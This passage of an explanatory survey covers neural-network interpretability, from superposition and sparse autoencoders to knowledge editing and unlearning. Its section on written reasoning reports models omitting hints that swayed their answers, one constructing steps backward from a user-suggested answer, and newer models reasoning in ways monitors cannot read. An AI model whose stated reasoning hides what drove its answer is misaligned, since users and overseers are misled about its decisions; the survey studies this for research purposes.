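and kept the rule with the lowest score. E is the share of test images on which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures how long the rule would be if someone wrote it out as plain if-then rules, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A larger β penalises length more heavily.

For one unit in the first layer of a network that recognises clothing, a heavier penalty produced simpler but less accurate rules. With little penalty, the best rule required 5 of 13 conditions on the pixels to hold. This is equivalent to 1,287 if-then rules, one for each way of choosing five conditions from 13. A mild penalty produced a 3-of-4 rule, equivalent to only four if-then rules, but its error was about 1.7 times the first rule's. A heavy penalty produced a rule with a single condition and about five times the first rule's error.

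The results were worse in deeper layers. In the second layer of one network that recognises handwritten digits, rules with an average complexity of 0.144 still disagreed with the units 6.1% of the time. A rule of about that complexity would require 7 of 23 conditions to hold, which is equivalent to about 245,000 if-then rules. The third layer was harder to describe in most of the networks. Many of its inputs seemed too weak to include in a rule, but together they had a noticeable effect.

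These figures also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Odense and d'Avila Garcez used the network's real activity as the input to each layer's rules. In a complete translation, each layer's rules would instead use the output of the rules for the layer below, including their mistakes.

The final layer was usually much easier to describe with rules. Rules that used as few as three of its 128 inputs often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. But those inputs come from the third layer, so a reader would learn which units determined the answer but not what they represent. In one network, which had first learned to reproduce its images, no rule described the final layer accurately.

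A more thorough search might find better rules, since this one considered only M-of-N rules and used a shortcut to search them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez say their results "at least tentatively" support the view that distributed storage makes it impractical to extract rules from a network's inner layers.

### Storing more features than there are neurons

Another possible reason for the difficulty is that single neurons are the wrong things to describe. A network may store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

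Suppose a network with two neurons represents three features: Texas, coffee and music. It can do this with the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in evenly spaced directions. When several features are active, their patterns add up. A later part of the network can read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adding the results.

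| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Texas reading | Coffee reading | Music reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coffee | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Texas and coffee | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it reads any single feature perfectly. When two features occur together, it reads each at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in one text out of 100, two or more will occur together in only about three texts out of 10,000.

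The first neuron seems to make no sense by itself, because its activation rises for Texas and falls for both coffee and music. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations. In one, a network stores only as many features as it has neurons, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could store Texas as (1, 1) and coffee as (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

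### Separating the features again

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activity x of a group of neurons and rebuilds it as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of fixed length, and each f is the non-negative strength of one feature. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active at a time.

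In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could use one pattern for each direction along each neuron, but it would then need two features to rebuild the activity for coffee, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. With a pattern that points directly at coffee, it needs only one feature, with a strength of 1. The penalty therefore favours the three original patterns, even though nobody has labelled the data. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

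Features can rebuild the activity well and still be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four leading designs it compared accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so they cannot be checked this way.

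### One answer, step by step

A list of features also leaves out how they interact. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a method for following these interactions through a language model as it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

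They first trained a replacement model, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts what the neurons in each layer pass on. It had 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. They removed the points and arrows that contributed little and grouped related features by hand. The graph also has error points, which mark where the replacement model differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these points.

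One prompt asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The graph contained evidence of both:

```
Dallas  ──> Texas ──────────┐
                            ├──> say "Austin"
capital ──> say a capital ──┘

Dallas  ──── shortcut ──────────> say "Austin"
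```

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues still had to test whether the original model worked the same way. A feature can also be active whenever the model gives a particular answer without helping to cause that answer. If a lamp came on every time the door in the earlier example opened, removing its bulb would not stop the door from opening.

They therefore changed the features in the original model and watched the output. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

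In a further test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one state with another. They traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step contributed to the original answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin alone would not explain why the model named California's capital.

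Such an experiment holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects in the earlier layers are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The method can also reveal things that the output does not. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these planned words at the line break altered how the second line ended, but the same change at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

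The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for those, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

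### Simpler tools for practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoder features had not helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe did better on prompts unlike those used in training, and it needed little computation. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

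In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that detecting harmful intent was the wrong test. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's concepts perfectly, a classifier built on a few of them might not do much better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that he had changed his mind for several reasons. Autoencoders had also failed at other practical tasks, and they had many known faults, such as missing features. Because the probe had done much better, he also suspected that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept.

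Another contributor to the discussion suggested instead that the model's concept of "harmful" might differ slightly from the one the researchers used to label the prompts. A feature for the model's concept would match those labels less well than a probe would, but it might better predict when the model will refuse a request.

A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody has examples that isolate the unwanted concept. His group had used features to stop a program that guesses people's professions from relying on their gender, without any data that separated the two. He conceded that the task was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words also works well.

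### Reading single neurons after all

By 2026, several groups had returned to studying neurons, which autoencoder features were meant to replace as the units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. They repeated the task of going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, this time without first training a replacement model.

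*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped collect that evidence. The best-known mixed neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames such mixtures mostly on faults in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

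Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative half of a neuron's range. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

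Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later in training also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence of letters. Someone who saw only the final list might call it a mixture, but the order in which the responses developed explains how they are connected. Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on such judgements, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

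*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. AI agents wrote the descriptions for a larger Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These tests are more demanding than asking whether a description sounds reasonable, although random text is a fairly easy comparison.

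The other evidence comes from Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B fires for questions on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

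Facts were still spread across neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. But most of the neurons they changed represented concepts related to the fact. Distributed storage may therefore hinder inspecting a fact less than correcting it.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token, a word or part of a word, to leave their predictions almost unchanged. It allowed the same 2.9% loss of performance that Tigges and colleagues had measured. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

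At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 800 hours to read 286,000 descriptions, and that would cover a single token. A network made of readable parts can therefore be too large to read as a whole, like Cyc's 20 million statements. The circuit behind one particular answer can be much smaller, so tracing answers through neurons may still be possible. The figure also doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

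*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

### When a feature counts as knowledge

An observer might take active Texas features as evidence that the model knows Dallas is in Texas. Under Newell's definition, the observer may say so if attributing this knowledge to the model predicts its behaviour. A stricter standard would also consider how the model produces its answers.

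Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the standard of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. It falls between explicit knowledge, such as a statement in Cyc that the program retrieves and uses, and mere conformity to a rule, which requires only that the outputs match the rule. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a system must contain a structure that plays the rule's role in producing the outputs, even if nobody can read the rule directly from that structure.

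Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It gives "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and after other sentences about the tower. Davies sets three conditions for saying that it tacitly knows where the tower is:

- Its inputs and outputs must have a meaning, as words do.
- One internal structure must be at work in all its answers about the tower's location.
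- Those inputs must share some property that brings this structure into play.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the second condition. An experimenter can tell the difference by altering the structure behind one answer about the tower. If the answers share that structure, they will all change together, whereas in the memorising network only one will change.

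Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet the third condition, because the pattern for a word varies with its context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only have to be close enough to engage the same structure. The evidence comes mainly from edits to a model's weights that also changed its answers to rephrased questions, and Budding calls it preliminary.

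By this standard, the Dallas experiment is suggestive but incomplete, because it showed only that the Texas features caused one answer. To establish tacit knowledge that Dallas is in Texas, Lindsey and colleagues would also have to show that the model uses the same link from Dallas to Texas to answer other questions, such as which state's laws apply in Dallas. Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall facts through several paths makes it less likely that a single, neat structure exists.

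In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points to another gap. A feature for Texas stands for a concept, but knowledge that Dallas is in Texas is an attitude to a proposition, which can be true or false. The Texas features could be active while a model reads a denial that Dallas is in Texas, or a novel in which it isn't. Chalmers proposes that the field aim for "thought logging", a running record of the propositions that a system believes, wants or considers probable. He concludes that existing methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, are still some way from providing one.

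Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions for counting something inside a language model as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that the model does not represent a statement and its denial as both true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
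- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy is not enough without the other criteria. In earlier experiments, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, and found that they often failed on statements containing "not". Such probes had probably learned something that happened to correlate with truth in their training examples.

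The Dallas experiment gives strong evidence of use, since changing the features changed the answer, but it did not test coherence or uniformity. A statement in a knowledge base meets the condition of use by definition, but it can still be inaccurate. Cyc's builders required coherence only within each context.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that researchers also lack an agreed account of when a network counts as implementing a symbolic system. They expect the truth to lie between networks simply running such a system and having nothing in common with one. If so, some of a network's knowledge may meet all these conditions, while some may never be clearly described in words.

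### Written reasoning and Mycin's trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not a reliable substitute for examining the network. It resembles the explanation Mycin gave when a doctor typed WHY, but Mycin displayed the rule it was actually running, whereas a language model's reasoning is more text from the same network that produces the answer. The text can influence the answer, because the model takes it in as it continues, but nothing ensures that it mentions all the other influences.

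In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A when the hint was there, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

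The experiment doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was false. The models could have answered these questions without writing anything down, whereas on a problem that needs many steps, they may have to do much of their reasoning in the text. But a hospital that wanted to know why a model had recommended a drug would need to know if something like the professor's remark had influenced the recommendation.

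Reading a model's features can show when its written reasoning misdescribes how it reached a result. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a maths problem to which the user had suggested an answer. Claude first chose the number that the calculation should reach and then found steps that led to it, but someone reading those steps would think they had produced the number.

Written reasoning may be even less informative in newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More of the models' reasoning can now be detected only by methods that inspect their internal activity.

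Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now focuses on methods that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting unwanted intentions that a model has not stated and finding the cause of a particular incident. Investigators need the internal equivalent of Mycin's WHY for one decision, but they do not need a list of everything the model knows.

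## Laboratory studies that change or remove knowledge in a trained network

Correcting one fact in a system often means changing others. When someone changes jobs, for example, their city and time zone may change too, but their date of birth does not. Knowledge-based systems had a method for handling these related changes by the end of the 1970s, and it provides a standard for judging repairs to neural networks.

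### Withdrawing a fact and what rested on it

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside an inference engine and records the reasons for each conclusion. It uses these records to trace the consequences of a change. Suppose a staff directory contains three linked facts about Ana:

```
1. Ana works for Harbour Bank.  (entered by a clerk)
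2. Ana works in Lisbon.         (from 1; the bank's only office is there)
3. Ana keeps Lisbon time.       (from 2)
```

If Ana leaves the bank, the clerk withdraws the first fact. The program then withdraws the second, which depended on the first, and then the third. Her date of birth stays, because it doesn't depend on the bank. If something else in the directory also placed Ana in Lisbon, such as a second job there, the city and time zone would stay too. Once the clerk enters a new employer with an office in Denver, the program can derive a new city and time zone.

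The program has to detect circular support. If another rule inferred people's cities from their time zones, the second and third facts would support each other even after the first was removed. The program therefore accepts a conclusion only if its reasons lead back to something that doesn't depend on it. A reason can also be the absence of a statement, such as the theft report in the door example. If that statement is added, the program withdraws the conclusion.

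A good correction, on this standard, changes everything that depended on the old fact and nothing else.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained network by altering its weights directly, without full retraining. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

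The researchers first looked for where a language model, GPT-2 XL, retrieves facts. They gave it 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). Then they added random noise to the model's representation of each statement's subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single point. Restoring it in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately, contributed most of this effect.

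Meng and colleagues therefore treated a matrix of weights W in one of these parts as a store of keys and values. The pattern of activity for a subject is the key k. Multiplying it by W gives the value, another pattern, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME works out the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

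Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys are usually distributed, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. If keys are uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction, and k\* has a length of 1, the formula becomes

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ

The part in brackets is the correction, the difference between the value the editor wants and the current one. The value for any other key k also shifts, by the correction multiplied by the overlap k\*ᵀk between the two keys. If the overlap is 0.6, the other key's value shifts by 0.6 of the correction.

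A small example shows how much damage that can do. Suppose a store records which city each person works in. Given a person's key, it returns a score for Lisbon and a score for Denver, and the higher score is the answer. Ana's key is (1, 0), Ben's is (0.6, 0.8) and Cleo's is (0, 1). All three work in Lisbon, and Ana is moving to Denver.

| Person | Scores before | After the simple update | After an update that protects Ben |
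|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ben | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Cleo | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.25, −0.75) |

The correction is (−1, 1). Ben's scores change by 0.6 of it, so the store now places him in Denver as well. Cleo's key does not overlap with Ana's, so her scores stay the same.

An engineer who knows about Ben can avoid the mistake by changing the weights only in a direction that Ben's key doesn't use. AlphaEdit, a later method, applies this idea to large samples of existing knowledge. In this example, however, the change to the weights is then 25% larger, and Cleo's scores now move. No update can change Ana's value and leave both Ben's and Cleo's unchanged, because Ana's key is a combination of theirs. As with the exception for guards in the door example, the difficulty comes from several facts sharing the same weights. Real layers have thousands of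 inputs instead of two, but the keys for different facts may still overlap because of superposition.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found the same pattern in real models. They measured how much a model's internal representations of two facts overlapped, edited one fact, and recorded how far the model's output for the other shifted. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between overlap and shift was between 0.70 and 0.92. The correlation would probably be weaker for random pairs, because they chose their 1,000 pairs to include both small and large shifts. Still, an engineer can use such a measure before making an edit to list the facts most at risk. These may include facts with no obvious connection to the edit, such as a fact about music when the edit concerns politics.

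### Whether linked facts follow

ROME did very well on its first tests. Meng and colleagues used false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, so that the model could not already have learned them. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4%.

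These tests don't cover what follows from the new fact. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so an engineer who changes which city the Space Needle is in has to separately edit the fact about that city's landmark.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested the consequences of 4,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then name the new brother's profession, identify Prince as the brother's sibling, and still name Prince's mother correctly. Each edit had about 19 to 27 such questions on average. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model could give before the edit, so missing background facts did not cause the failures.

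ROME and two other editors scored between 38% and 66% on average, depending on the model and the set of facts. They nearly always applied the new fact when the person was called by another name, such as Prince Roger Nelson, but did much worse on inferences. After editing with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, whose facts have more connections. On LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME.

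Of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, only 20.5% repeated the old answer. In 45% the model gave no answer, writing something like "unknown", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong name or unrelated text. In Ana's directory without dependency records, by contrast, her old time zone would remain, and someone who remembered her old job could recognise where it came from.

More recent editing methods have not solved this problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five of them, including AlphaEdit, to GPT-J. On average, an edit correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with it, but also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

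The second figure is surprisingly bad given ROME's small effect on similar subjects, but ROME's design may explain it. The key comes from the subject's name, which the model processes before the words that specify the question. Ana's employer, nationality and date of birth therefore have almost the same key, with an overlap close to 1. A new value for that key has to preserve everything else the old one encoded about Ana. To this end, ROME penalises changes to how the model completes "Ana is a", but that covers only part of the information about her in the model.

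Of the five methods, GLAME gave Huang and colleagues the best results. It uses a knowledge graph, an explicit network of facts, to work out what should follow from an edit. Their own method goes further. Before changing the weights, it uses logical rules to list the facts that should change, and adds a list of facts that should not. It then looks for values that suit both lists, and makes no edit if it can't find good enough ones. This improved both kinds of result by at least 7%. In effect, the method is an outside source for some of the dependency records that a network lacks.

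### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

ROME edits the layers where Meng and colleagues' tracing had located facts, on average across many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this works for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced where each one seemed to be stored, and tried to overwrite it at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

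Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing seemed to locate the fact. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

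ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when they used other measures of success, other editing methods and a second set of facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

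Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute. The original fact may still be in the network after the edit.

Someone who finds a false statement in a knowledge base also knows where to correct it, but knowing where a network stores a fact may be of little help in choosing which weights to change.

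### Success rates under realistic testing

By 2025, researchers were routinely reporting that about 96% of single edits worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editors on ordinary quiz-style questions that the model Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. Across the six editors, the model answered correctly only 38.5% of the time after an edit. With ROME the figure was 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% for a form of ordinary retraining.

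The questions were a little harder than those in earlier tests, but most of the gap came from how researchers had marked the answers. Yang and colleagues identified four practices that raised the scores:

- They tested the model with exactly the prompt they had used for the edit.
- They supplied the correct beginning of an answer before testing the next part. A model that had to answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" saw "Wilhelm Conrad" even if it would have begun with another name.
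- They cut the output off at the length of the correct answer.
- They gave partial credit for answers that were only partly right.

On Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% with the cut-off and 47.8% when the model could finish its answer normally. Without the cut-off, the model might give Röntgen's name and then repeat it or add something false. Some of the drop therefore reflects damage to the model's ability to stop rather than a failure to store the fact, though a user would notice either fault.

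Correcting a system in use also means making one edit after another. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across methods fell to 9.3%. Ordinary retraining achieved 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%, and ROME achieved only 0.1% on all three models. However, the retrained models kept at most about a fifth of their correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which puts new facts in an added module, left unrelated answers unchanged, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

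### Keeping a network stable over thousands of edits

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain much of this collapse. Editors such as MEMIT, an extension of ROME to several layers, can make thousands of changes safely if they calculate them together. When edits are made one at a time, each calculation starts from weights that earlier edits have already altered, and the changes accumulate. Liu and colleagues prove that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier ones, but at most logarithmically if it protects them in the usual way.

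Their solution stores the original weights and a running summary of all the keys edited so far. It uses these to calculate each new update so that the result is the same as if someone had made all the edits at once. The limit on how much the weights can grow then no longer depends on the number of edits. After 10,000 edits, the limit for the usual protective methods is about ten times as high.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 single edits:

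| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer to a rephrased prompt | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Old answer kept for other subjects | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

This is a large advance, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit in their ordinary forms had failed after 2,000 edits in a similar test on a Llama model. The model remains usable and retains most of its edits, but it gives the new answer to only about half of the rephrased prompts, which are closer to what a user would type. The score for other subjects, in the third row, is also very low, and this is where overlapping keys should cause trouble. On a second set of facts, the model did much better with rephrased prompts (84.5% after 10,000 edits) and kept 37.2% of its old answers.

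The running summary could also be used to undo an edit, though Liu and colleagues do not test this. The summary is a sum with one term for each edit, so someone who had kept an edit's key and correction could subtract its contribution and recalculate the weights as if that edit had never happened. This would give a network part of what Doyle's records give a knowledge base, but only for the edits, not for what the network learned in training. The recalculated weights would match exactly only if the edited layers didn't affect each other's calculations, and in some popular methods they do.

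Another approach is to adjust the scale of each edit. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editing methods that lasted longest all keep a running average and spread of the signals they use to calculate updates, and rescale each new signal accordingly. Two such methods remained stable over 20,000 edits to a Llama model, but their performance collapsed without the rescaling. Later edits worked better after earlier ones than without them, because the averages had become more accurate.

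Other recent results are less encouraging. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that with existing methods, Llama-3-8B began to lose both general and edited knowledge markedly after 5,000 of 20,000 edits. Several edits to the same subject can cause problems much sooner, as one would expect if those facts share a key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests a new method on such edits, and its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) attribute the problem to overfitting to the prompt used for the edit, and add training on how the model should respond more generally.

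A model's answers can also be corrected without changing its weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieve relevant new facts for each question, add them to the question, and lower the probability of the model's old answer. They report better results than existing editing methods on three sets of tests. The corrections remain explicit statements that an engineer can read and delete, so the method is partly a return to a knowledge base.

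### Removing knowledge instead of replacing it

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a network, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their personal data, or because the training data included instructions for making a weapon. Ideally, it would produce the same network as training without that data. Retraining from scratch achieves this, and it also removes anything the network had generalised from the data, as truth maintenance would. For a large model, retraining is far too expensive to repeat for every request.

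In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete data. They divide the training data into parts, train a separate network on each part, and combine the networks' answers. If there are ten parts, deleting one person's data means retraining only the network trained on it. The division works as a coarse dependency record because it shows which weights that data could have affected. However, each network is trained on less data, which can make it less accurate.

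Most methods for language models instead adjust a finished network until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Hase and colleagues' erasing experiment, for example, lowered the probability that GPT-J would complete a sentence about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid with "Spain". A low probability doesn't prove that the information is gone. An early layer might add 2 to the score for "Spain", and the edit might make a later layer subtract 2. The answer would disappear, but the early layer would still add 2, so any further training that weakened the later change would bring the answer back.

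Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this kind of hidden knowledge in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. They chose the facts so that the second group could not be inferred from the first, which meant that retraining should not have helped if the information was gone. For facts learned in the models' original training, retraining restored 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy.

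Rounding a model's weights, which engineers often do to save memory, can undo unlearning even though it teaches the model nothing. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities still had 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding cancelled the change.

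The reported success of unlearning therefore depends heavily on the test. Asking the original question is the weakest test, and asking rephrased or indirect questions is somewhat better. Retraining the model on related facts tests whether the information is still in the weights, but even if the model passes one such test, a stronger attempt might still recover the information. Researchers also need to check what the model can still do. After 1,000 ROME edits, the models in Yang and colleagues' study could answer hardly any questions correctly, so they would have scored very well on a test of forgetting that counted only unwanted answers.

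### When a knowledge base has no record of its reasons

Truth maintenance is a demanding standard that many knowledge bases would also fail to meet. The records cover only conclusions the program itself has drawn. If a clerk had copied Ana's time zone from a form, the program would treat it as a separate fact and leave it unchanged when she changed jobs. The result, a new employer with an old time zone, would look from outside just like a failed edit to a network.

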